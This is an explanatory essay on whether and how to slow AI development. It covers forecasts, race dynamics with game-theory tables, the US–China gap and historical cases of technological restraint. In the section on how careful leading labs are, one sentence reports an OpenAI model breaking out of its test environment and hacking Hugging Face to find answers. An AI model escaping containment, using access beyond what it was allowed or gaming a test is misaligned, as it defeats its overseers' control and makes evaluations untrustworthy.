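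In this comparison, alignment research corresponds to missile defence. lc argued that the more pessimistic people were about alignment, the more they should oppose AGI development and work to delay it. But lc found that the idea of persuading leading AGI researchers to stop was close to taboo among people who had devoted their lives to preventing an AI catastrophe. Grace later agreed that there had been something like a taboo, though she thought it still needed explaining. At least one commenter denied there was a taboo, saying that people had discussed the idea for years and simply disagreed with it.

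The post proposed an organisation that would talk to researchers, measure which approaches changed their minds and help them find other careers. It did not recommend sabotage. lc had already tried persuasion once, alone, by joining the online chat of EleutherAI, a non-profit collective that was building large language models and releasing them openly. lc argued politely with several members for about an hour. Some of them admitted that a piece of research they had published was a mistake, and that they perhaps enjoyed publishing impressive work too much. Soon afterwards the group did more to use its models for alignment research. That isn't strong evidence that the conversation helped, since EleutherAI had already hinted at such plans, and lc didn't know whether it had any lasting effect.

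One commenter thought the comparison with Iran failed because Iran has a limited supply of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, while AI has many researchers, laboratories and chips. lc replied that very few people could do the most advanced work, so it would matter if many of them left. But lc conceded that this kind of delay would probably fail once few secrets remained, or once everybody knew that AGI could be built for one to ten billion dollars. The largest AI companies now spend more than that every year, and many developers know how to train a large model. Persuading researchers one at a time therefore looks less promising than it did in 2022. Limits on chips or training runs don't depend on secrecy in the same way.

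Other people worried about how such arguments might affect readers. One commenter on *Don't die with dignity* pointed out that buying time could look like a way out, and that it is easy to think of terrible plans for doing it. A terrible plan can look rational to somebody who assumes, often without noticing, that nothing else could work. Doing great damage is also much easier than solving alignment, so the harm done by a few readers who drew the wrong lesson could outweigh the good done by many others. The post's author thought the concern legitimate, but replied that people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. The commenter had identified a real weakness in arguing from a very high p(doom), since almost any harm then begins to seem acceptable.

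Another early text, *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* (2022), opens with the emotional burden of watching the world end. Its author writes that thoughts of the shrinking timeline had invaded nearly every part of life. A year later, the author added that they had not thought about the subject very carefully at the time and had been "feeling quite emotional about the lack of effort". They still believed that many of the reasons people had given against slowing AI looked foolish in hindsight, though some had been good.

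The author now preferred a different proposal, a conditional halt under which new systems must be reasonably interpretable, meaning that people can understand what goes on inside them, and must pass a set of safety benchmarks. If enough people became convinced of the danger, the author would add a hard cap on the computation used in any training run, and would lower it over time because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. For example, if improved methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, the cap would have to halve every year just to keep the strongest models at the same level of ability.

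### A forecast that changed somebody's mind

The clearest recorded case of urgency changing a person's strategy is a comment on lc's post. The commenter had argued for years against trying to ban or slow AGI research, but now thought it was a good idea if a well-coordinated group did it after a lot of planning.

The commenter used to argue from a comparison with climate change. Governments find it very hard to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists almost all agree about the harm. The commenter thought AGI was a harder case, as if there were no climate scientists and the only recognised experts on fossil fuels worked for oil companies. The best course was therefore to convince people inside the AI industry, and success there would put the cause in a better position than the climate movement. That meant not antagonising them by calling for bans, "at least not yet".

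The commenter had changed their mind for two reasons. Their median date for AGI had moved from about 2040 to about 2030, and they no longer relied on a ban or slowdown getting easier as AGI came closer. They had once assumed it would, because alarming demonstrations and small disasters would alert people to the danger.

The commenter had never ruled out bans in principle, but had thought it was too early for them. The old plan was to win over the industry first and ask for restraint later. A forecast of AGI in 2040 left eighteen years to do both, and the new forecast of 2030 left eight. The shorter timeline persuaded the commenter that the time for bans was now, though it wasn't evidence that a slowdown would work. Short timelines can probably do no more for the argument than remove the option of waiting, which matters a great deal to people who were waiting but not to people who thought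 a slowdown was useless or harmful.

The two reasons also support each other. If slowing AI got easier near the end, someone with short timelines could still reasonably hold back, since the easier period would also come sooner. Some later evidence favours the commenter's original assumption. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees, including senior people from all the major Western laboratories, signed a statement asking the United States government to help them pace AI progress. Clark describes it as a plea that followed warning shots. Hardly anyone would have predicted such a statement in April 2022. However, it was only a request for help, and much of the time had passed by then.

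### The short timelines in hindsight

More than four years later, the people who predicted fast progress in 2022 look much more accurate than those who didn't. In March 2023, less than a year after the first alarm, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, one of the tests in the Metaculus question on weak AGI. Robotics, which was part of the question on strong AGI, has progressed more slowly.

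The more demanding forecasts are still unresolved. The condition in the AI Impacts survey was that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, which they don't yet do. Cotra's original test was a world economy that doubles every two and a half years, and growth is nowhere near that rate. The three-to-seven-year window in the anonymous fire-alarm post runs from April 2025 to April 2029.

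Forecasters who already had short timelines have since shortened them. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point at which an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030.

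They rely heavily on the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can finish with a given reliability. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long this horizon takes to double from five and a half months to four. He also cut the horizon he considers necessary for an Automated Coder, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. That cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the new rate. Unlike Cotra in 2022, he kept the milestone the same and changed only his estimate of what it would take to reach it. But that estimate is a matter of judgement, and it accounts for a fair part of the shift.

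Evidence from outside the benchmark supported the same conclusion. Kokotajlo reports that AI agents had improved at programming faster than his group expected over the previous three to five months, and that many more people were using them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached an annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. The group also compares events with *AI 2027*, the scenario of very rapid progress that it published in 2025. Progress had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, a pace that would still bring an Automated Coder in 2028.

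The premise that powerful AI was near has held up well. A median forecast of 2030 for AGI was early even by the standards of April 2022, but now looks ordinary. A company with an Automated Coder can probably build stronger systems much faster, though the coder itself is not necessarily dangerous.

The AI Futures Project also reached lc's conclusion. In July it called for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence forever, but they think people can slow it down until the world is ready. They are asking for a delay of over a decade, while Yudkowsky expected restraint to gain about two years. Kokotajlo discussed the plan, "AI 2040: Plan A", on a Lawfare podcast and explained why he had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt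 it. Under his April forecast, policymakers had about two years from the plan's publication before AI companies would no longer want to do without automated programmers.

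## Would slowing down hand the lead to someone worse?

Someone who wants dangerous AI to arrive later may still doubt that slowing any one developer would help, because the others would carry on. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the best-known version of this objection in his August 2022 essay "Why Not Slow AI Progress?". He imagined a campaign to shame AI companies as environmentalists shame oil companies. He argued that it would do the most harm to the companies most sensitive to public shaming, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the campaign persuaded their leaders, or their employees quit, the lead would pass to the companies just behind, such as Facebook and Salesforce, which he thought cared less about safety.

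Alexander thought the choice might be between OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040 and Facebook building it in 2044. He expected OpenAI to try whatever half-finished alignment methods existed by then, even if they took time and money, but Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible". Regulation could slow all American companies at once, but it wouldn't bind China, so Alexander added a third possibility, that China would build it in 2048. He said he had made up 2040 and 2044. If the real dates were 2030 and 2060, he thought, the extra thirty years might improve alignment so much that even sceptics would pay attention.

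The underlying fear is of a race dynamic, in which developers become less cautious because each expects another to get there first. A single team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace and wait until it was confident. Alexander therefore wanted the leading teams to stay ahead, apart from his wish to keep their goodwill.

Alexander's objection depends on who is ahead, how far behind and how much less careful their rivals are, and which developers the pressure affects. It is strongest when careful developers have a small lead over reckless ones and only the careful ones respond to criticism. A law that slowed every American company equally would still help China, but it wouldn't help Facebook overtake OpenAI. Alexander even imagined the largest companies welcoming rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

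Thirty extra years to work on alignment can make up for almost any lack of care by the developer, but four extra years can't make up for a large one. Suppose again that solving alignment is equally likely to take any time from zero to fifty years from 2022. Researchers then have a 36% chance of solving it by 2040 and a 44% chance by 2044. If OpenAI in 2040 would certainly use the solution, Facebook in 2044 is the better bet only if it is at least 82% likely to use it too. For China in 2048 the figure is 69%. If the dates were instead 2030 for OpenAI and 2060 for Facebook, the chances of a solution by then would be 16% and 76%, and Facebook would need to be only about 21% likely to use it.

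Alexander's own history of the industry also counts against relying on careful developers to win, because the wish to have a responsible developer in the lead produced three competitors. People worried about AI helped found all three companies he called careful. He speculates that DeepMind hoped to gather the talent in one place so that nobody would need to hurry. OpenAI's founders then probably started a race with DeepMind, and some OpenAI researchers later left to found Anthropic, which they presented as more careful still.

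### What kind of race it is

In her December 2022 essay, Grace answered Alexander by asking what people mean, in terms of game theory, when they call AI an arms race. She described three games in which two players each have ten units of wealth and decide whether to spend one unit to build a weapon, or an AI. In the tables below, each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

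In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone spends one unit and takes everything the other owns, which is worth ten, for a net gain of nine. If both build, each spends one unit and takes nothing.

| Arms race | Other holds back | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **You build** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Each player scores higher by building, whatever the other does. If the other player doesn't build, building scores 9 instead of 0, and if the other does, it scores −1 instead of −10. Both players therefore build and get −1 each, although they would each have got 0 if neither had built.

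Grace's second game, the "suicide race", is the same except that if anybody builds, everybody loses everything.

| Certain ruin | Other holds back | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0, 0 | −10, −11 |
| **You build** | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |

Now holding back is always better, even if a rival is about to build, because whoever builds loses a unit and wins nothing. Grace thinks this is the right comparison for anyone who believes that powerful misaligned AI means near-certain death.

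Few people are that pessimistic, so in the third game building has a 50% chance of ruining everybody. If the players survive, they go back to the ordinary arms race. Each payoff is therefore the average of the matching payoffs in the first two games.

| Even chance of ruin | Other holds back | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **You build** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

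The best move here is to match the other player. If they hold back, building yields −1 and holding back yields 0. If they build, building yields −6 and holding back yields −10.

Grace noted that very low odds of ruin would bring back the arms race and very high odds would bring back the suicide race. She didn't calculate the thresholds, but they follow from her payoffs. Let p be the probability that building ruins everybody. Somebody who builds alone gets 9 with probability 1 − p and −11 with probability p, which averages 9 − 20p. Building alongside a rival averages −1 − 10p. Somebody who holds back gets 0 if the rival also holds back and −10 if the rival builds, because they lose everything whether the AI ruins the world or the rival takes it over.

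Building alone therefore beats mutual restraint when 9 − 20p > 0, or p < 0.45. If the other side is building, building too beats holding back when −1 − 10p > −10, or p < 0.9.

| Probability of ruin | Best move if the other holds back | Best move if the other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Build | Build |
| 0.45 to 0.9 | Hold back | Build |
| Above 0.9 | Hold back | Hold back |

On these payoffs, many people who take the risk seriously would still be in an arms race. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 5 to 10% and Grace put it at about 19%, both far below 45%. Only someone about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would be in the suicide race.

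### Guessing what the other side will do

When p is between 0.45 and 0.9, mutual restraint is stable, because neither player gains by building alone. But mutual building is stable too, so each player has to guess what the other will do. If the chance of ruin is even and the other player will build with probability q, the average payoff is −1 − 5q for building and −10q for holding back. Building is therefore better when q is above 0.2. So a player who is 75% sure that the rival will hold back (q = 0.25) should still build, although both would be better off if neither did.

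This is a serious weakness in Grace's answer, because rivals in AI are rarely even 80% sure of each other. The case for restraint gets stronger as the danger grows. In general, building is the better choice when q exceeds 2 − 0.9/p, a threshold of 50% when p is 0.6 and 80% when p is 0.75. Grace accepted that holding back may make no sense if you know your opponent is racing anyway. She recommended talking to the opponent, because in her games restraint becomes the right choice for both once each believes the other will choose it.

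Public statements have not made it easy for China to believe that America would keep to a mutual slowdown. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would lose the country's competitive edge to China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate shared the aim of containing China. Someone in Beijing who agrees with these experts will not see an American slowdown as evidence that America would keep to a mutual one.

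Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project now calls for delay, discussed a related criticism of his own work in his Lawfare interview. The researcher Richard Ngo had told the group that writing so much about a race with China strengthened a harmful idea. Ngo would rather deny that it is a race, since a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. In Grace's terms, he thinks policymakers believe they are in the first game when they are in the second. Kokotajlo said Ngo might be right, but that his group had wanted to start from what people in Washington already believed.

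Grace's tables also treat the two players as equals, so mutual restraint gives each of them 0. Real rivals are not equal, and a country that is behind when both stop may have to stay behind. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Suppose the third game included a penalty for accepting second place. If the penalty were more than one unit, a tenth of what a country owns, the country would do better by building alone, at −1, than by joining in mutual restraint. It would then build whatever its rival did, and the rival, expecting this, would build too. A threat works by lowering the payoff from building, while a concession raises the payoff from stopping.

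### What the made-up numbers can show

Grace says she made up all these parameters, and she points out that extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of building an AI. The games show that having a rival isn't enough to make racing rational, because that also depends on the danger and on what the players expect of each other. They don't show which game real governments and companies are in.

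Restraint becomes much easier to sustain when ruin is far worse than losing to a rival. Suppose ruin means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, while losing to a rival still means a loss of 10. If the other player holds back, a player should now do the same once the probability of ruin exceeds about 0.08, down from 0.45. The new threshold is within the range that the surveyed researchers gave. If the chance of ruin is 50%, a player should build only when more than 92% sure that the other will.

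The upper limit stays at 0.9, however, because a rival who is certain to build creates the danger of ruin whether or not you join in, and you can affect only who wins if everyone survives. That reasoning holds only if a second builder adds no danger. If each builder separately has a probability p of ruining everybody, the limit drops to about 0.68 with Grace's original numbers. If ruin also counts as a loss of a hundred units, the limit drops to about 0.09, so anyone who puts the danger of each project above roughly 9% should refuse to build even against a rival who certainly will.

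Much depends on whether joining a race makes it more dangerous, and Alexander's assumptions about this differ from those in Grace's simple games. In her games, p is the same whoever builds. Alexander objects that p depends on the builder, and that a careful builder who gets there first may prevent a careless one from doing so. Grace needed a larger model to account for this.

### Helping a rival to be safe

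She introduces the model with a typical conversation between herself and her friends. She says there is no incentive to race if the prize is mutual death. They reply that there is a slim hope of surviving, that the other side will build AI anyway, and that it would be a bit better if their own side were in control. She asks whether they would do more good by working on safety, which helps everyone. They answer that the other side might not use their research and probably has worse values. She suggests that any humans with access to vast intelligence could probably create something close to utopia. They fear that the other side would "lock in" a poorly thought-out version of its values, making it permanent before anybody could correct it.

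The result was a spreadsheet in which two players, Alice and Bob, each divide their effort between safety and capabilities. One of them builds AGI first, and Alice's chance of winning rises as she invests more in capabilities relative to Bob. Each player's total safety is their own safety work plus a fraction of the other's. The value of the outcome depends on who wins, whether the winner's AI is aligned, and how likely that winner is to lock in something bad. In a second version, the players choose a speed, and the amount of alignment work is a fixed input.

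Grace then gives an example that sounds like a case for racing:

- An unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre.
- A mediocre lock-in is worth 5% as much as utopia if it is a good one, and minus 5% if it is a bad one. You would always choose a good one, while your opponent has a 5% chance of choosing a bad one.
- With an aligned AGI you would always reach the best outcome, while your opponent has a 5% chance of ending up with something mediocre and bad.
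- Your opponent puts everything into capabilities.
- If you do the same, you have a 50% chance of winning. If you put everything into safety, you have none.
- Half of your safety work carries over to your opponent.

In her model, the best choice is still to put everything into safety and go as slowly as possible. A simplified calculation, which is not hers, shows why. Suppose utopia scores 100 and doom 0, and an unaligned AGI that causes neither doom nor lock-in turns out as well as an aligned one would in the same hands. Winning with an unaligned AGI then scores about 86, and losing to an opponent with one scores about 82. If you both race, the expected score is the average, 84. If your opponent wins with an aligned AGI, the score is about 95, so if your safety work gets them halfway to alignment, you can expect about 88. You give up any chance of winning, but winning would have added only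 about 4 points, because your unaligned AGI would have been almost as dangerous as your opponent's.

The result depends on how much of the safety work carries over. If only a tenth did, all-out safety would score about 83 and racing would be better. The two strategies score the same when about 18% carries over. Alexander's remark about Zuckerberg is relevant here because a company that thinks the danger is imaginary may not adopt methods that take time and money, even if someone else has already paid for the research.

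Whether racing makes sense depends even more on how bad the opponent is. In Grace's example, the opponent spoils a good outcome only 5% of the time. If that rose to about 13%, racing flat out would do better than putting everything into safety, even if half the safety work carried over. Many people in Washington would put the chance that the Chinese government would misuse superintelligence far higher than that, and many in Beijing presumably think the same about the American government. Grace's example therefore shows that a person needs a fairly low opinion of a rival before racing makes sense at a 7% risk of doom, and that they should be able to say roughly how low, but it doesn't show that going slowly is best.

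The example also has only two players, and neither changes speed in response to the other. Grace thinks her models are flawed in many ways but better than the intuitions behind racing. She concludes that people in such a situation can't easily tell whether to go faster or slower, because the answer depends on several quantities that nobody knows well.

She also objected to the assumption that only the United States can act. If America would gladly slow down but can't because China would barge ahead, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could propose a mutual slowdown and America would accept. This conclusion follows for anyone who cites China as the obstacle and sincerely believes that America would otherwise slow down.

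### How far behind the followers are now

Alexander's made-up dates put Facebook four years behind OpenAI and China eight years behind. The measured gap between the United States and China is much smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines many tests into one capability index. American companies have built every model at the frontier of that index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the American lead was about six months.

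According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. A likely explanation is that developers train on the public questions, or on similar ones, which makes open models look closer to the lead on public tests than they are. The comparisons also leave out models that companies use internally and haven't released.

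A gap of a few months strengthens Alexander's objection in one respect. If the leaders stop and their rivals don't, the world gains only as much time as the rivals need to catch up. On the assumption about alignment used above, six extra months raise the chance of a solution by one percentage point, which is too small a gain to justify a much less careful winner. The short gap also limits what the leaders can do by themselves. One option Kokotajlo describes is for American companies to slow down a little but stay ahead of China. With a six-month lead, they could delay by only a few months.

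Model quality may be the wrong thing to measure, though. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander later estimated that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that this is worth a lead of one to two years. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, puts the advantage at about nine times. He assumes that a slowdown would be good for safety and asks whether the United States could keep its lead if it ran frontier research below full speed, perhaps by capping the computing power that laboratories spend on it, while still putting AI to use. He concludes that it could, because its lead of several years in computing power matters more than a few months' lead in research. A country with slightly weaker models and nine times as many chips can still run far more copies of them.

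If ten times the computing power is worth a lead of one to two years but Chinese models are only six or seven months behind, Chinese laboratories must be making up the difference. They may be using their chips more efficiently, or they may be learning from American models. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as two Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, and that laboratories short of chips can partly compensate by getting more out of each one. The two explanations have opposite implications for a slowdown, because American restraint would give Chinese laboratories less to learn from but would not affect their efficiency.

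It is harder to measure how much more careful the leaders are. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its closed environment during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. OpenAI is one of the three companies that Alexander trusted to care. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't currently take the loss of control over AI very seriously, so there may well be a real difference in attitude. But as Grace argued, it is futile for the more safety-minded team to win if it doesn't know how to make its AI safe enough to survive.

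The careful companies have also taken both sides of the argument. In a policy paper, Anthropic hoped that democracies would secure a commanding lead by 2028, helped by export controls and measures to stop rivals from copying American models. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow their rate of progress, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman echoed him. Alexander correctly predicted that pressure would work on companies of this kind, but he didn't foresee that their leaders would ask the whole industry to slow down. An industry-wide slowdown would remove the part of his objection about Facebook but not the part about China.

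### Whether slowing America would slow China

Kokotajlo now thinks that the part about China may be largely mistaken. In July 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argued that the most effective way to slow Chinese AI is to slow American AI, because so much Chinese progress comes from American progress. He had three routes in mind:

- Some of what Chinese developers use is public. Everyone could see that Anthropic had invested heavily in AI that writes software and that this was working, so others did the same.
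- Other information is meant to be secret but leaks. Kokotajlo assumes, without direct evidence, that Chinese intelligence services have deeply penetrated all the American AI companies.
- Chinese developers can also use "distillation", which means training a model on the output of a stronger one.

His group's main proposal, "Plan A", is a verified deal between the two countries. But in the interview he said it might have been better to begin with regulation at home. He suggested requiring American companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which he thought might now take up half. He guessed this would slow progress by 25 to 50% and that China would catch up only a little. He stressed that he hadn't worked the idea out in detail.

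In a simple model, a follower moves as fast as the leader, and a share s of its progress comes from the leader's work and slows when the leader does. For every month the leader falls behind its original schedule, the follower falls behind by s months, so the gap narrows by 1 − s months. A leader that starts L months ahead can therefore delay by a total of L/(1 − s) months before the follower catches up.

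| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | Delay that uses up a four-month lead | Delay that uses up a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 6 months |
| Half | 8 months | 12 months |
| Four fifths | 20 months | 30 months |

At half speed, the leader falls six months behind schedule every year. If it starts with a six-month lead and the follower owes half its progress to the leader, it could keep that up for two years before the follower caught up. Catching up doesn't mean the follower would then overtake the leader. A follower that owes four fifths of its progress to the leader would move at only a fifth of its former speed once it had nobody to learn from. The essay *America First* makes this point when it calls the idea of a capability race somewhat misleading. Chinese laboratories may be racing to keep up without being able to take the lead if American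 progress slows.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much of each new foreign model derives from American ones. *America First* calls for somebody to measure this, and admits that its own argument is speculative and rests mostly on a few tweets. It also says that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American developers now rely on. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but according to *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* (Osmonbekov, 2026), analysts also attribute the narrowing gap to efficiency.

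The share could also change during a slowdown. A Chinese company that copies because copying is cheap might do more original research once there was less to copy. Americans who couldn't do the work they wanted at home might move abroad. Both would reduce how long the United States could delay without losing its lead.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask instead how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips and espionage as well as distillation. They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and because American companies can do something about it.

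Preventing copying is better for the leader than slowing down and hoping the follower slows too. If half of China's progress came from American work and the United States could cut off all access to that work, China would drop to half speed, and American companies could run at half speed indefinitely without losing any of their lead. The United States can't cut off all access, because some of what Chinese developers learn is which ideas have worked, and a company that sells a successful product can't keep that secret.

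## Could AI be slowed, and would trying make enemies?

People who argue about rivals assume that a company or a country could slow AI down if it chose to. Some people doubt this because they think technology follows a set path and somebody will eventually build anything valuable enough. Others think a slowdown is possible but worry that campaigning for one would turn AI researchers against the people trying to make AI safe. Grace tried to answer both groups in her December 2022 essay.

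### Technologies that people held back

Grace observes that the world pursues hardly any of the technologies open to it. Nobody builds machines for spreading caviar on roads, because nobody would gain by it, and she argues that the same is true of an AI that would probably destroy the world. People might build one by mistake, but they have no strong economic incentive to do so. That is reassuring only if the people able to build such an AI agree about the danger. So Grace also lists technologies that she guesses are valuable but that concerns about safety or ethics have drastically slowed, including strep A vaccines, nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, and the cloning and genetic editing of people.

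Her most striking example concerns group A streptococcus, or strep A, a bacterium that causes sore throats, scarlet fever and rheumatic heart disease. Grace writes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The FDA did issue a rule in January 1979, which it removed in June 2006. But according to the FDA's *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005), the rule was meant for old licensed products, mostly mixtures of killed bacteria sold for ailments such as colds, asthma and arthritis. Their makers had no proper evidence that the products were safe or effective. The expert panel behind the rule had said it was not condemning the purified vaccines then in trials, but developers understood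 the rule to cover those too.

*The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape* (Walkinshaw, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes studies from the 1970s in which researchers gave volunteers purified vaccines and then deliberately infected them. The vaccines were up to 89% effective, with no serious side effects. The safety scare came from an earlier trial in Boston, which *Safety of Streptococcus pyogenes Vaccines* describes in detail. Doctors gave 21 healthy siblings of rheumatic-fever patients weekly injections of a cruder vaccine for 18 to 33 weeks, with no control group. Two of the children developed rheumatic fever and a third possibly did. According to *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines*, all three had first caught strep A naturally, and nobody reported a trial of a strep A vaccine for 25 years.

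So the rule probably held the field back for decades, but "banned" is too strong. Kong, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Engaging Broader Stakeholders to Accelerate Group A Streptococcus Vaccine Development*, date the first results from a new generation of vaccines to 2004 and 2005, before the FDA withdrew the rule. They also report that there was still no licensed vaccine in 2025, nineteen years after the withdrawal. The rule therefore can't be blamed for all 500,000 deaths a year over the 27 years it was in force. The bacterium has many strains, and manufacturers expect to earn little from a vaccine. One vaccine that covered 26 strains did well in trials, but its development stopped for commercial reasons, according to *Current Progress in the Development of mRNA Vaccines Against Bacterial Infections*. A misunderstood regulation can evidently stall a technology that few companies are eager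 to sell, but AI companies are much more eager to sell theirs.

### Nuclear power

After Grace's essay, AI Impacts began investigating "resisted technological temptations", cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mostly on others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger wrote up three cases. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), on nuclear power, is the strongest evidence for Grace's position because the sums involved are large and the restraint has lasted.

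In the United States, regulators slowed nuclear power more than protesters did. Local protests stopped a planned plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, but the movement that grew out of such protests never won a national ban. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, meanwhile, kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. After 1978, the next reactors to be started and eventually finished were two in Georgia, begun in 2013.

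Heninger estimates that better regulation could make nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. At that difference, moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear would save the country $16 billion a year and avoid about 20,000 early deaths from air pollution. Replacing natural gas, which has become cheap, would save little money directly and avoid about 2,000 deaths. The temptation to build nuclear plants was therefore larger when coal was the main alternative.

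Germany and Italy gave up nuclear power through political decisions. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to bring nuclear power back, 94% of voters rejected the plan in a 2011 referendum, soon after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Fukushima also led Angela Merkel's government to decide to close Germany's plants, and the last of them shut in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year, while the reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth $0.2 billion a year.

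It is debatable how much of this was deliberate restraint. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as just one factor in the industry's troubles. CEPS's *Brussels is edging towards pragmatism over nuclear energy* (2026) blames delays and cost overruns, as well as Fukushima, for the failure of a European revival in the 2000s. Overruns result partly from regulation, so it is hard to separate the effects of restraint from those of cost. Other countries also kept building. France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, and the world's total capacity continued to rise after Chernobyl, though more slowly, as GZERO Media (2026) points out.

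Some of that restraint is now weakening. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law to phase out nuclear power gradually, as Lory (2025) reports in *Why nuclear energy is making a comeback across Europe*. Belgium still shut three reactors that year, according to the German safety organisation GRS, while Taiwan closed its last one. By February 2026 the Belgian and Italian governments were both planning a return to nuclear power, according to Euronews' *Which EU countries could reverse their nuclear energy phaseouts?* (2026). One cause is data centres' demand for electricity. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that the revival serves almost only AI, and that officials are using a supposed AI race with China to justify discarding safety limits. Even if that is exaggerated, restraint that lasted for decades is weakening now that people want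 the electricity more.

### Biology's rules for itself

Grace says countries barely pursue human cloning and genetic editing, even without explicit coordination, though these technologies are valuable and might make a country more competitive. The history mostly supports her. A 1997 European treaty prohibits heritable changes to the human genome, and a protocol to it prohibits cloning people, but Britain, China and the United States never joined. All three still adopted strict limits. For example, Britain bans both practices by law, and since 2015 the US Congress has stopped the FDA from considering any trial of edited embryos.

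The rules did not prevent the first attempt. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. The authorities learned of it too late to stop him, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. For this technology, a late punishment may be enough, because one experiment harms a few people at most and the sentence deters others. Parents also have less reason to edit embryos, since they can avoid most of the same inherited diseases by screening them. Even so, American start-ups raised money in 2025 to research embryo editing.

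The Asilomar rules, which Grace takes as a model for AI, involved much smaller losses. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the moratorium with precautions graded by risk, ruling out only a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 a company had made human insulin in bacteria. The conditional halt worked as intended, but the field was tiny, most of the researchers depended on public grants, and hardly any had a product to sell.

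Asilomar also had no effect on people who wanted weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but during the same years it built up a huge secret programme that used the new genetics. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), which draws lessons from Heninger's cases, Rick Korzekwa calls the programme the best example he can think of where a government did something widely seen as unethical because it expected to get away with it.

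### How far AI resembles these cases

Heninger's other two cases are geoengineering and challenge trials. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and yield benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No large country does it, because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. The geoengineering study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), attributes the lack of research to opposition from most climate scientists and some environmental groups. In challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, as they did in the strep A studies of the 1970s. Such trials might have brought COVID vaccines more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

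The table compares these technologies with AI in three respects that affect how hard restraint is. The ratings are rough.

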